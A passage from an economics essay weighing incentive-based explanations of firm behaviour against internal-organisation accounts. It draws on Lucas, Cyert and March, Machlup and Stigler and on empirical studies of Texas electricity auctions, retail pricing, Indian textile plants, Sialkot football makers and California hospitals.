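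Now suppose everyone knows the credit will end after a year. The company pays $900,000 for the machine plus $126,000 for the use of the money. At the end of the year the used machine is still worth $850,000, because buyers can no longer get the credit on a new one. The annual cost is therefore $176,000. The temporary credit has cut it by $114,000, compared with $29,000 for the permanent credit.

Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by assuming that companies expected every tax change to be permanent. Lucas considered a credit that was usually off for five years and then on for one. When it came on, the amount of equipment companies wanted would rise by about 4.5 times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. For a credit that came and went every year, it would rise by about seven times as much. Lucas expected a more realistic treatment of delays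 to lower the 4.5 somewhat, but still thought the true effect could be several times Hall and Jorgenson's estimate.

Anyone who studied the company's buying habits from the inside, but only under permanent tax changes, would have made the same mistake. Lucas's critique therefore also applies to explanations of internal mechanisms that only list routines. A model of what the company wants and can afford may still work after the rules change and the old routines no longer describe what it does.

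However, that model also needs an assumption about what companies expect. Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of policies that followed simple, stable rules which everyone understood, but he saw little hope of predicting the effects of one-off measures. To assess the American credit of 1962, an economist would have to work out what companies believed the government's policy was, which was difficult or perhaps impossible because the credit was new. So economists may have to find out what managers believe before they can use the model, even though it was supposed to make such enquiries unnecessary.

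Hausman and Lucas are both worried about patterns that held only under the old conditions. Which of them gives the better advice depends on what the new rule leaves unchanged. Suppose the new valves cost fifty times as much as any safety device the company has bought before. An analyst going by the company's habits would expect it to fit them, but one using the compliance rule would not. If all spending above $1m goes to a finance committee, somebody will compare costs before the valves are approved, and the incentive explanation will probably be right. If safety equipment is exempt from the committee's review, the engineers will probably order the valves as usual, at least until the accounts come out. To choose between the two predictions, the analyst needs only one fact about the inside of the company, its approval procedure.

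### Firms that settle for good enough

Simon's own alternative to profit maximisation began with the limits on what people can know and calculate. He suggested that they look for an option that is good enough and then stop, which he called satisficing. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, turned this idea into a theory of companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They regarded a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others who want different things. The sales department wants a full warehouse so that it can deliver quickly, while the finance department wants as little money as possible tied up in stock. (Graham Allison later applied similar ideas to governments.)

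Their model has five main steps:

1. Members of the coalition bargain over targets for production, stock, sales, market share and profit. They don't fully resolve their conflicts, and the company often deals with the targets one at a time.
2. The company follows its standing rules and compares the results with the targets. As long as it meets them, it changes little.
3. When it misses a target, people look for a solution. They start close to the symptom and close to what the company already does.
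4. The company adopts the first solution that is good enough. If it can't find one, it searches more widely, cuts spending that it tolerated in better years, or lowers the target.
5. Experience changes the targets, and also where people look next time.

Slack has an important role in this model. Cyert and March thought companies usually pay members of the coalition more than is necessary to keep them, for example through high wages or generous dividends. In a bad year they can cut these extras before the coalition breaks up. This gives the model some predictions that differ from those of profit maximisation:

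| Situation | Profit maximisation | Cyert and March |
|---|---|---|
| A change in working methods would save $2m a year, and profits are above target | The company makes the change | Probably nobody looks for it |
| The same change is available, and profits have fallen below target | The company makes the change | People start looking and may find it |
| Two companies face the same costs and fines but have different profit targets | They act alike | They may act differently |
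| Sales fall because the product is out of date | The company compares all the remedies, including a new product | It tries more advertising first |

The first two rows offer the clearest test, since a company that maximises profit shouldn't need a bad year to find savings. But a burst of cost-cutting after a bad year wouldn't be conclusive, because managers might have been afraid of losing their jobs, which is also an incentive.

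Cyert and March also tried to predict individual decisions. In one department of a large store, the buyer set ordinary prices by dividing the cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $12 sold for $19.95. A computer program that followed the buyer's rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent. An outsider using only a theory of supply and demand could not have come close. But the program couldn't predict what would make the store replace the 0.6 with another number. By Alchian's argument, the rule may have survived because it was about right for that kind of shop.

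Machlup (1967), in *Theories of the Firm*, doubted that any of this made much difference to the predictions economists care about. Suppose the government raises the import duty on goods that compete with a company's products. One vice-president wants to raise prices and another wants to increase output. Any compromise they reach will probably be in the direction that profit maximisation predicts. Managers may also take some of the extra profit as leisure, through coffee breaks and golf. Output will then rise a little less than it otherwise would, but nobody would seriously expect it to fall. Machlup lists a dozen possible departures from maximum profit, including biased reports from subordinates and engineers' pride in their work. He accepts that any of them may be real, but thinks they are very unlikely to reverse the direction of a firm's response in a competitive industry.

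This is a good defence of predictions about direction, but it is less useful to a regulator deciding how large a fine to set, because that decision depends on the size of the response. A company that is meeting all its targets may also not respond at all. If the choice is whether to fit valves, for example, the tank is then left in the same state as if the company had done the calculation and refused.

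Machlup defends the assumption of profit maximisation only for industries with many firms and effective competition. Where there are only a few firms, he agrees that economists need a richer account of what motivates the people who run them. There are only a handful of AI developers, so he would presumably not have relied on profit maximisation alone to predict what they do.

Other economists reply that settling for good enough may be the most profitable policy, because searching costs money. A manager who accepts a quote of $2m for the valves, when another supplier would have charged $1.97m, has made no mistake if finding that supplier would have cost $50,000. But the manager can't know what a longer search would have turned up, so deciding when to stop is as hard a calculation as the one that satisficing was meant to avoid. The reply also makes it harder to test the theory that firms maximise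 profit, because an analyst who may assume any search cost can describe almost any decision as the most profitable one available.

### Theories that explain everything

An analyst can use reputation, like search costs, to explain whatever the company does. If the company leaves the valves out, the analyst can say that the fine was too small, and if it fits them, that it was protecting its reputation. Either explanation may be correct, but an analyst who was ready to give both has not predicted what the company would do.

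Appeals to long-run profit carry a similar risk. Machlup saw no point in treating a firm's wish for security as a motive separate from profit. He wrote that only a fool would think maximising speed means driving at 120 miles an hour regardless of curves and bumps. That is sensible, but a cautious decision and a bold one can then both count as maximising long-run profit, depending on which risks the analyst believes the managers had in mind.

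Machlup had faced this problem in a dispute with Richard Lester in the *American Economic Review* in 1946. Lester had sent questionnaires to manufacturers and concluded from their answers that wages had very little influence on how many people they employed. Machlup questioned what such answers could show. He also compared businessmen to a driver overtaking a lorry, who, like Friedman's billiard player, acts without doing the arithmetic.

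Machlup also said that the costs and revenues in the theory were the ones businessmen perceived or imagined. This makes the theory more plausible but much harder to refute. If a company keeps all its workers after a wage rise, an economist can say that its managers must have expected higher sales, and if it dismisses some, that they must not have. Machlup recognised a similar problem in 1946, when he warned that the theory becomes a set of definitions if everything a businessman does counts as maximising some mixture of money and other satisfactions. He therefore preferred to keep the other satisfactions separate from money profits.

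Twenty years later, Machlup apologised for having written as if the theory were about real businessmen one could interview. He described the firm in price theory as an imaginary link between a change in conditions, such as a higher wage, and a change in market prices. On this view, the theory can still be wrong, because prices may move in the opposite direction from the one it predicts. But it is no longer meant to explain how any actual company behaves, so anyone who uses it that way goes beyond what Machlup was prepared to defend.

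In a 1955 article, Machlup had also argued that a theory's basic postulates are rules of procedure, which economists don't have to test. Melitz disagreed; he thought it valuable to test every sort of economic assumption. Machlup had heard people say that he won the battle with Lester and Lester won the war. If the war was about whether economists should give up maximisation, he called it a draw. Textbooks still taught maximisation, while journals kept publishing research on alternatives.

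Harvey Leibenstein and George Stigler had a similar argument over wasted effort. Leibenstein claimed in 1966 that firms commonly produce much less than they could with the workers and equipment they have, and he called this X-inefficiency. One example was two oil refineries in Egypt, less than half a mile apart. For many years, output per worker at one had been nearly double that at the other. Then new managers took over the weaker refinery, and it improved quickly with the same workforce.

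Stigler replied in 1976 that people who produce less are usually getting something else they want, such as an easier day. Differences in output might also come from differences in inputs, including managers' ability. He thought the idea of waste would not be useful to economists until they had a theory of error.

Stigler's reply keeps the assumption that individuals maximise something, but gives up the prediction that the refinery will maximise its profit. It treats the waste as an agency problem, in which the managers enjoy an easy life at the owners' expense. This may often be correct, but it doesn't help to predict how much a refinery will produce unless the analyst can say beforehand how much its managers value an easy life. Leibenstein's theory has a similar problem. He thought people work harder under pressure, but if the only sign of weak pressure is high costs, weak pressure doesn't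 explain those costs.

Both theories become testable once their supporters commit to specific predictions. If the managers are giving up income for leisure, they should take less leisure when it means giving up more income, for example when the owners start paying them a tenth of any savings. If new managers double the output for the same pay, Stigler can still attribute the increase to their ability, but he would need evidence of that ability from their earlier jobs.

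The remedy is to specify the incentives, and the conduct they should produce, before the event. In the valve example, the analyst would write down the cost of $2m, the fine of $5m and the 10% chance of detection. Suppose the analyst also concludes from previous cases that a company caught without valves would lose at most $10m of business. The expected loss is then at most $1.5m, which is less than the cost of the valves, so the prediction is that the tanks will have no new valves in January. If the valves are there, the analyst may suspect that the company's reputation was worth more than $15m, enough to justify buying them, but that is a new hypothesis and has to be tested on a new case.

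Someone who expects the valves to be fitted because of the company's culture should be equally specific about who will order them, by what date, and what result would show the prediction was wrong. One failed prediction proves little about either approach, so it is better to score many. An analyst who makes a prediction about each of fifty companies with 80% confidence should be right about roughly forty. If only twenty-five predictions come true, the analyst has probably left out something important.

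### Explanations at different levels

Some disagreements about incentives arise because people are asking different questions. Machlup gives four about cotton textiles: what prices will be, what the X Corporation will charge, how a rise in wages will affect prices, and how it will affect what the X Corporation charges. He thinks price theory can be used to answer only the third, and then without reliable numbers. It may provide a presumption about the fourth, but evidence about the company could overturn it.

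Like Alchian, Machlup offers predictions about groups rather than individuals, and the group has to be large. Theory predicts that fog will slow traffic down, but if there are only a few cars on the road, their drivers may all be confident enough to keep up their speed. Predicting the speed of traffic on that road requires studying the drivers, which may or may not be worth the expense.

Jackson and Pettit (1992) argue in *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* that a more detailed explanation is not always better. They quote and reject Jon Elster's view that more detail is an end in itself. In one of their examples, a sealed glass container cracks while someone is heating water in it, because a molecule struck the glass and broke a particular bond. As with Woodward's gas, the individual molecules hardly matter. An explanation that names only that molecule omits the fact that the water was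 boiling, so another would almost certainly have cracked the glass if that one had missed.

The same reasoning applies to the lost notice about the valves. Suppose any manager who read it would have weighed the $2m cost of complying against the expected penalty. If that penalty was $0.5m, the company ignored the rule because the notice was lost, but would have ignored it anyway because the penalty was so small. If the expected penalty had been $4.5m, the company would have complied had a manager read the notice.

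The claim that it would have happened anyway needs its own evidence, and the best would probably come from similar plants where the notice did arrive. If most of them also left the valves out, the incentive explanation is well supported. If most fitted the valves, somebody has to find out what happened to the notice.

Other questions are about why companies differ, and incentives may not explain that. Suppose one company leaves the valves out and its rival fits them. If the two had the same costs and faced the same fine and the same inspectors, none of these can explain the difference. Perhaps the rival has a large customer that audits its suppliers, in which case an incentive still explains it. If there is no such customer, the explanation is probably inside one of the companies. Timing raises the same problem. If reducing tank inspections would have been profitable for a company at any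 time in the past six years, the savings can't explain why it reduced them in March, but the arrival of a new finance director in February might.

The philosopher Uskali Mäki has argued along similar lines that some theories of the firm only appear to be rivals, because they answer different questions. This is a good reason to agree on the question before arguing about the answer. A historian may want to know why a particular company cut its inspections in March, while an insurer who covers a thousand plants may only want to know how many will cut inspections if the price doubles. The insurer would waste money by investigating the finance director responsible for each plant.

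Regulators often need to predict what one particular company will do next. Incentives give them a starting point. Suppose a rule requires companies to fit valves, and 90% of companies ignore it when the valves cost more than the expected penalty. With no other information, the best estimate is a 10% chance that a company in this position will obey. The regulator then learns that the company's engineers paid for the last safety device without asking the finance department. If engineers did this at 60% of the companies that obey and 5% of those that don't, then out of every 1,000 companies in this position, they did it at 60 that obey and 45 that don't. The chance that this company will fit the valves therefore rises from 10% to 57% (60 of 105).

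## Tests of whether firms do what would pay them

Simon objected that nobody could check whether firms maximise profits without knowing which price and output would be most profitable. In a few industries, researchers have enough data to estimate this and compare it with what each firm did. Others have run experiments inside firms, changing what managers know or how workers are paid, to see whether the firms had been missing profits.

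### Electricity bids in Texas

Electricity generation suits this kind of test because a power station's running costs depend mainly on the price of fuel and how efficiently the station burns it, and outsiders can find out both. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, studied the Texas market from its opening in 2001 until January 2003. Generators sold most of their electricity through private contracts. The grid operator used an auction to adjust the remaining 2–5% at short notice, for example when an afternoon was hotter than expected. For every hour, each firm submitted a schedule of how much more or less it would produce at each price. Everyone then traded at the single price that balanced supply and demand.

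The most profitable schedule satisfies the equation *p* − *c* = (*S* − *Q*) / *r*. Here *p* is the price, *c* is the cost of producing one more unit, *S* is the amount the firm supplies, *Q* is the amount it has already promised under contract, and *r* is the amount of sales it would lose to rivals if the price rose by $1. Suppose a firm supplies 700 megawatts (MW), has promised 500 MW, and would lose 20 MW for each $1 rise. A $1 rise brings in an extra $200 an hour on the 200 MW it sells beyond its contracts. The firm should keep raising its price until the hourly profit on the 20 MW it would lose is also $200, which is when the price is $10 above cost. If it had only 40 MW to sell beyond its contracts, it should ask for $2 above cost.

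Hortaçsu and Puller scored each firm on a scale where 0% is what it would have earned by staying out of the auction and 100% is the most it could have earned. They looked at a quarter of an hour in the early evening on weekdays, leaving out days when transmission lines were congested. Some of the results for their 35 firms were:

| Firm | Most it could have gained per hour | Share it achieved |
|---|---|---|
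| Reliant | $4,333 | 79% |
| Brownsville (municipal utility) | $343 | 50% |
| City of Bryan (municipal utility) | $488 | 45% |
| TXU | $3,159 | 39% |
| Calpine | $2,214 | 37% |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe | $2,380 | 6% |
| Extex Laporte | $1,497 | −81% |

Of the firms with large stakes, only Reliant came close to the benchmark, although Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that these firms generally did. TXU, the largest generator in Texas, scored 39%, lower than two small municipal utilities. The median firm scored 15%. Among firms that did their own bidding, scores did rise with size, on average by almost 9 percentage points for each extra 100 MW of potential sales.

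Most of the low scorers missed out on profit because they asked too high a price. On one day in May 2002, Guadalupe had a generating unit that could produce more electricity at a cost of $28 per megawatt-hour, but it offered no extra power until the price reached $33. A firm as small as Guadalupe had little influence on the price, so it should have bid close to its costs. Bids like these made it almost certain that the operator would not buy extra power from the firm.

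The firms could have done much better by using public information. The operator published the combined bids of all firms after two days. Hortaçsu and Puller calculated what each firm would have earned if it had chosen its best bid by assuming that its rivals would bid as they had three days earlier. A firm using this rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for a firm that knew its rivals' bids in advance.

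These scores cover only a small part of each firm's business. If the firms sold their contracted electricity as profitably as possible, which nobody has checked, they earned an average of 80% of their potential profit overall, and Reliant earned 98%. The researchers had to infer each firm's contract position from its bids because the contracts were secret.

### The cost of knowing how to bid

An economist who shares Stigler's view would say that the low scorers faced costs the researchers hadn't measured. Hortaçsu and Puller largely accept this. A market participant told them that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3m to set up and $1m a year to run. Denton's municipal utility could have gained at most $31 an hour, or about $270,000 a year, so staying out was clearly sensible.

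This defence is weaker for the larger firms. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) studied 12 firms in the same market during the first half of its second year. By then, each firm had had 8,760 hourly auctions to practise on. The best possible bids would have earned each firm between $4.3m and $37.4m a year more than staying out. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that every hour of the year was as profitable as the early evening. But even a quarter of the lowest figure would roughly cover the $1m running cost.

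Hortaçsu and colleagues checked several other explanations. The firms' generators could change output at short notice without significant extra cost. Larger firms didn't have more flexible equipment. Collusion was unlikely, since many of the small firms earned nothing from the auction and somebody would have had to pay them for staying out.

A two-month shutdown at a nuclear plant in autumn 2002 tested which incentives firms respond to. The loss of about 2,300 MW left the remaining firms facing less cheap power from rivals, so they could profitably raise their prices more steeply. The three largest of the 12 firms did so. The three smallest did not, although they adjusted their bids when their own costs changed, so they were responding only to incentives that came from their own costs.

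The researchers learned from interviews in 2004 that the bigger firms had large trading floors, custom software and several employees with PhDs. Smaller firms had few traders, and the people in charge of bidding tended to be specialists in running the plant. The researchers also searched LinkedIn and other websites for the people who had probably run each firm's bidding. Firms where at least one of these people had a degree in economics, business or finance bid more skilfully, and size mattered less once the researchers accounted for this. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only 12 firms and identifying who had been in charge involved some guesswork.

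Hortaçsu and colleagues predicted the bids with a cognitive hierarchy model, which sorts firms into levels. A level-0 firm meets its contracts and otherwise stays out of the auction. A level-1 firm chooses the most profitable bid, assuming that all its rivals are at level 0. A level-2 firm assumes that its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. The researchers estimated that the smallest firm had about a 50% chance of being at level 0. Their model explained 67% of the variation in profits, compared with 49% for a model in which every firm made its best possible bid. When they estimated their model without data from the nuclear shutdown, it also predicted profits during that period better than the best-bid model did.

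Pakes (2017) pointed out, in a discussion also titled *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, that the model in an early draft required detailed assumptions that no one had tested before. One is that unsophisticated firms stay out of the auction. The researchers assumed this partly because the worst performers did stay out. The main version of the model uses only each firm's size to predict how skilfully it will bid. An outsider can look up a firm's size, so in this market it was possible to improve on a pure incentive explanation without interviewing anyone.

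Differences in skill can even reverse the predicted effect of a merger. A merger of two competing generators is usually expected to make the market less efficient, because the merged firm has more power to raise prices. But if a large, skilful firm takes over a small, unskilful one, it may start selling cheap electricity that the small firm had been offering at too high a price. In the researchers' simulations, mergers of this kind made the market more efficient, while mergers between large and medium-sized firms made it less efficient. Machlup thought internal imperfections were very unlikely to reverse a prediction about an industry's response, but he assumed many firms and effective competition, whereas in Texas two firms owned 42% of the generating capacity.

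### One price for every shop

Supermarket chains have far more experience of setting prices than the Texas generators had of bidding. In *Uniform Pricing in U.S. Retail Chains* (2019), Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow used checkout data from 73 American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains to see whether the chains charged more in shops where customers cared less about price. Most charged almost the same price for a given product in all their shops, although local incomes and competition varied widely.

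DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated how strongly each shop's customers reacted to prices and used this to calculate the most profitable price. If a 1% price rise reduces sales by *e*%, the best price is the cost multiplied by *e* / (*e* − 1). For an item that costs the chain $2, the best price is $4 in a shop where *e* is 2 and $3 in a shop where *e* is 3. They estimated that the median chain gave up $16m of profit a year by not varying its prices this way.

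A loss of this size is easy to overlook. If the chain in the example charges $3.40 in both shops, it loses about 3% of its profit on the item in the first shop and about 4% in the second, even though $3.40 is far from the most profitable price in either. A manager looking at either shop's accounts would see a healthy profit. To discover the loss, somebody would have to vary the prices and analyse the results, and a chain that charges the same price everywhere gives its analysts little price variation to study.

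The estimate has weaknesses too. It assumes that a chain's costs don't vary much between shops and that competitors wouldn't change their prices in response. A chain that cut its prices in towns where it has competitors might start a price war there, so charging the same everywhere could be more profitable than the estimate suggests. Customers might also resent paying more than people in the next town. People in the industry often mentioned this risk to a chain's image to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, but they also mentioned managers' inertia.

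Differences in average prices between chains were broadly consistent with the profit-maximising benchmark. So an analyst who knew only the chains' incentives could have predicted fairly well which chains would be expensive, but would have been wrong to expect large price differences between the same chain's shops in rich and poor areas.

### Energy savings that factories turned down

Factories often reject investments that look very profitable. Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, studied an American government scheme that sends teams of engineering students and academics to small and medium-sized factories to look for ways to save money. Between 1981 and 2000, the teams recommended 38,920 energy-saving projects, such as better lighting or more efficient motors, at the 9,034 plants in the sample. The average project cost $7,400 and was expected to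 save $5,600 a year. On average, projects were expected to pay for themselves in 1.29 years. The plants carried out 53% of them.

Plants were more likely to adopt projects that paid back sooner, as an incentive explanation would predict, but the difference was surprisingly small. Adoption fell from about 65% for projects with a nine-day payback to about 40% for those with a nine-year payback. Someone predicting adoption from payback alone would therefore have often been wrong at both ends of the range.

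The managers behaved as if they wanted their money back within one or two years. For equipment that lasts ten years or more, this means demanding a return of 50–100% a year, far above the cost of borrowing. Managers report similar rules in surveys about many kinds of investment. In this case, an analyst who had asked the managers about their rule would have predicted their decisions better than one who looked up the interest rate, although Machlup doubted that questionnaires could reveal how businessmen decide.

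Managers were around 40% more sensitive to a project's cost than to its annual savings, which is hard to reconcile with any calculation of payback. A 10% rise in cost lengthens the payback period by about as much as a 10% fall in annual savings, so the two changes should put managers off about equally. Perhaps managers trusted the quoted cost more than the promised savings, or perhaps the cost determined who had to approve the project. Anderson and Newell cite survey findings that some projects above a certain cost fail to get approval, whatever their benefits, because of budget limits or because a different level of management controls them.

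Unmeasured costs probably explain why managers rejected some of the engineers' advice. Changes to a plant's operations, such as new maintenance schedules, were cheap and had short paybacks, yet plants adopted only half of them, possibly because some would have required a temporary shutdown. Managers also sometimes knew more than the engineers. Notes in the records mention plants that replaced only the half of their lighting that offered most of the savings. But the records also suggest that some plant managers already knew about good projects and used the engineers' report to persuade their superiors. Plants' reasons for refusing projects were often too vague for Anderson and Newell to rule out internal bureaucracy as a cause.

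About 42% of the plants either accepted every recommendation or rejected every one, in almost equal numbers. Some of this is chance, since a plant with only one recommendation had to do one or the other. It may also mean that the plants differed in ways that had little to do with each project's merits. The study can't settle this, because the savings are engineers' estimates made before the work was done, and nobody measured them afterwards. It also had no comparison group of similar plants without an audit, so it can't show how many of the projects would have gone ahead anyway.

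### Consultants in Indian textile plants

Experiments can get around some of these difficulties, because researchers can improve a firm's practices and then measure what happens. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did this in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), an experiment with 17 textile firms near Mumbai. They paid a large consulting company to spend a month assessing each of 20 plants. At 14 of them, chosen at random, the consultants stayed four more months to help introduce 38 standard practices, such as recording defects, maintaining machines before they broke down and tracking yarn stocks.

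Productivity at the plants that got the full programme rose by 17% in the first year, compared with the others. Bloom and colleagues estimated that each plant's annual profit increased by roughly $300,000, more than the consulting would have cost at market rates. Although the firms had around 270 employees on average, their owners had been giving up a large profit year after year.

The consultants recorded why each plant had not adopted each practice. Often the owners hadn't heard of it. Many had heard of the better-known practices but did not believe they would be profitable. Some, for example, saw no need to record defects because they thought their cloth was as good as their competitors'. Without those records, they had no figures that might have changed their minds.

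Friedman would have expected better-run competitors to drive these firms out. Bloom and colleagues think this didn't happen because owners were reluctant to trust anyone outside the family with senior jobs. A well-run firm stopped growing when its owner had no more sons or brothers to manage new plants, so badly run competitors kept their customers.

The experiment's main weakness is its size. Only 17 of the firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and those may have had more to gain than most. The profit figure is also an estimate based on defects, stocks and output, not taken from the firms' accounts. When the team returned eight or nine years later, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often after a change of manager, though they were still better run than the comparison plants. Winter's point that selection needs stable habits applies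 to these firms, because some of them couldn't keep a profitable practice even after experts had installed it for free.

### The football cutters of Sialkot

The Indian owners lacked information that a consultant could supply. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (2017), by David Atkin and colleagues, describes a case where the people with the information had a reason to withhold it. Sialkot, in Pakistan, is a centre for making footballs. A standard ball has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones, which workers cut from sheets of artificial leather with a metal tool called a die. Hexagons fit together without gaps but pentagons don't, so the cutters waste some of the material around each pentagon.

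The researchers designed a new die that cut about 8% more pentagons from each sheet by packing them more tightly. This reduced the total cost of a ball by only about 1%, but that was a worthwhile saving for firms whose profit margins averaged around 8%. The die was cheap, and nearly every firm stood to gain from using it.

The researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and showed them how it worked. An incentive explanation predicts that these firms would use it, since it was free and saved money on every ball. After 15 months, only five had made significant use of it.

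The explanation lies in how the firms paid their cutters. Most cutters earned a fixed amount for each panel and nothing for saving material. The new die slowed them down, at least until they got used to it, so it reduced their pay. Suppose a cutter who normally earns $5 a day works 20% more slowly for the first 25 days, and so loses $25. If the material saved is worth $10 a day, the owner gains $250 over the same period and continues to gain after that. The owner could compensate the cutter and still profit.

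But the owner first had to know that the die was worth having. Owners who don't cut panels themselves naturally ask the cutters about a new cutting tool, and some cutters told them that it didn't work well. An owner who believed this had no reason to offer compensation. Changing the customary pay arrangements would also have taken some effort, which made little sense for a tool that the firm's own expert had called useless. When the researchers asked owners why they weren't using the die, many mentioned their cutters' unwillingness. (One large firm that did adopt it paid its cutters a fixed salary.)

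Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second experiment on the 31 firms from the original group that were still in business. They reminded all the firms about the benefits of the die. At about half the firms, they also offered one cutter and one printer (the worker who prints the designs on the panels) a bonus of roughly a month's pay for showing the owner that they could use the new technology competently. The bonus offer raised the share of firms that adopted the technology by around 30 percentage points.

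An analyst who looked only at the firm's profits would have predicted that the owners would use the die, and would usually have been wrong. The cutters' pay would have been a better guide, since it gave them a reason to resist the die and suggested that a modest payment would reduce their resistance. Incentives therefore explain the outcome very well, but only the incentives of the people who held the information. This agency problem was unusually cheap to fix because the whole disagreement was over a few weeks of slower work.

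Only 31 firms took part in the second experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and its cause isn't completely clear. The workers had to demonstrate the die to the owner, who saw for the first time that it worked. The owner may also have taken a stranger's willingness to pay for the demonstration as a sign that the die was valuable. Both explanations still depend on what the owner knew, and the reminder that the other firms received doesn't seem to have had the same effect.

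### Where firms come close to the benchmark

Reliant came closest to the benchmark of any firm in these studies. It had a lot of money at stake, made the same kind of decision every hour, could compare its bids with the market's results within days, and was large enough to employ specialists. Firms in Britain's electricity market seem to have moved towards the benchmark more slowly. Kasberger and Woodward (2025) cite Doraszelski and colleagues' finding that bids there fitted the theory of profit-maximising competition three to four years after deregulation. Kasberger and Woodward don't think the theory applies to rare auctions or to those held soon after deregulation or a major shock.

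Repetition and quick feedback were not enough on their own to make firms bid well. The small generators in Texas bid in the same hourly auctions as Reliant and could see the same published bids, yet their scores improved by only about 10 percentage points a year. Several of them told Hortaçsu and Puller that they didn't have the staff to go back over their old bids. The follow-up study found even less learning, with firms offering no more electricity at the market price in the second year than in the first. Selection through takeovers didn't make up for the lack of learning, since only one of the firms in the follow-up had changed owners by 2005.

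High stakes were not enough to make firms do what would pay them either. TXU could have gained nearly three-quarters as much as Reliant, but its score was only about half of Reliant's. Hortaçsu and colleagues also cite Massey and Thaler's finding that American football teams consistently overvalue the first players picked in the annual draft. These teams have plenty of money at stake and employ full-time experts. But each team makes only a few early picks, waits years to see how a player turns out, and never finds out how the players it passed over would have done for it.

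This last difficulty also affects the supermarkets and the textile plants. A supermarket chain sees its daily sales, but not what it would have sold at a different price. An owner in Mumbai could see cloth leaving the factory but had no record of what the defects were costing. Feedback helps only if someone who can change the decision can use it to compare what the firm did with what it could have done.

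There are too few close fits to show how much each of these conditions contributes, especially as they tend to occur together. Large stakes, for example, justify hiring experts, who make better use of feedback. A good record in one part of a company also may not carry over to another. Reliant's traders had been through 8,760 auctions by the end of the market's first year, whereas the manager of a chemical plant may decide only once in a career whether to fit a second valve to every tank.

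## Firms with the same incentives and different owners, managers or cultures

The Texas generators bid in the same auctions under the same rules, yet some came much closer than others to the most they could have earned. They also differed in size and in how much they stood to gain, so we can't tell from their scores how much a firm's internal workings matter when incentives are equal. Other researchers have looked for firms that face the same rewards and penalties but have different owners, managers or norms. If such firms behave alike, an analyst could have predicted their conduct without studying their internal workings. Shared incentives can't explain any differences in how they behave.

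### How the comparison works

Suppose twenty chemical companies face the same fine for missing valves, the same valve price and the same chance of inspection. Families own ten and investment funds own ten. Eight of the family-owned companies fit the valves, but only three of the fund-owned ones do. Ownership might explain the difference, but the funds may also have bought older plants, where fitting a valve costs more, or companies that were already careless.

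Researchers can check for earlier carelessness by comparing companies before and after a sale. Suppose the plants that funds buy carry out 90% of their scheduled tank inspections before the sale and 70% afterwards, while similar plants that nobody buys go from 90% to 85% over the same years. Economists using a method called difference-in-differences would attribute the extra 15-percentage-point fall to the sale, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Hidden differences in cost are harder to rule out, because a new owner often changes a plant's costs as well as its habits.

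A comparison that finds no difference can also mislead. If the fine is ruinous and inspectors visit every plant, all twenty companies will probably fit the valves, whatever their owners are like. The same companies might behave very differently from one another under a weaker rule.

### Hospitals with three kinds of owner

In 1990 California created a programme that paid hospitals extra for treating the poor. Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, used it to compare 397 hospitals: 209 private nonprofits, 104 private for-profits and 84 owned by government bodies, typically counties. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or had Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. It then received $240 to $1,052 on top of the usual payment for each day a Medicaid patient stayed. A typical hospital just below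 the threshold could gain about $3m the following year by attracting a few more poor patients. Uninsured patients counted towards the threshold but brought in no daily payment, so hospitals still lost money on them.

Nonprofit managers can't legally share out their hospital's profits, so they might make less effort to earn them. They might also care more about the poor, in which case they would spend the extra money on treating them. Duggan found little sign of either. Each type of hospital treated the following share of the state's patients:

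| Owner | Medicaid, 1990 | Medicaid, 1995 | Uninsured, 1990 | Uninsured, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private nonprofit | 45.1% | 55.8% | 47.9% | 41.5% |
| Private for-profit | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Government | 42.5% | 29.3% | 37.6% | 48.0% |

Private hospitals, both for-profit and nonprofit, took on more of the patients who had become profitable and fewer of those who hadn't. Duggan also compared hospitals that had a lot to gain from the programme with hospitals of the same type that had little to gain. Among those with a lot to gain, the programme brought for-profits about 540 extra Medicaid patients a year and nonprofits about 700, a difference well within the margin of error. Government hospitals gained none.

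Nonprofit hospitals also saved most of the money they received from the programme. For every $100, their net worth rose by about $85, nearly all of it in financial assets, while that of for-profit hospitals rose by about $100. Duggan concludes that nonprofit managers were no more altruistic than for-profit ones. The evidence that nonprofits saved most of the money is fairly strong, but the evidence on how they compare with for-profits is much weaker, because the margin of error on the $15 difference is about $100 either way. Hospitals that were still saving in 1995 may also have spent the money on patients later. Nonprofit hospitals get fewer donations and less volunteer labour than most charities, so they may behave more like businesses.

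For every $100 the government hospitals received, local governments cut their subsidies by about $104. An administrator who won $3m for a county hospital would therefore have lost about $3m of its subsidy, and had no financial reason to compete for patients. The hospitals' lack of response therefore doesn't show that public managers don't care about money. Economists call this arrangement a soft budget constraint, although the term usually describes a state that covers a public firm's losses rather than one that takes away its gains.

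So the three types of hospital faced different incentives, although the state's payment formula was the same for all of them. An analyst who had read only the formula would have been wrong about the 84 government hospitals, but could have predicted the result by also asking what the counties would do with their subsidies, without knowing anything about the managers.

### Clinics and nursing homes that changed hands

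Dialysis clinics use machines to clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that covers most of these patients, paid all clinics by the same rules. *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance* (Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues, 2019) compared how each of more than 1,200 independent clinics treated similar patients before and after a large chain bought it between 1998 and 2010.

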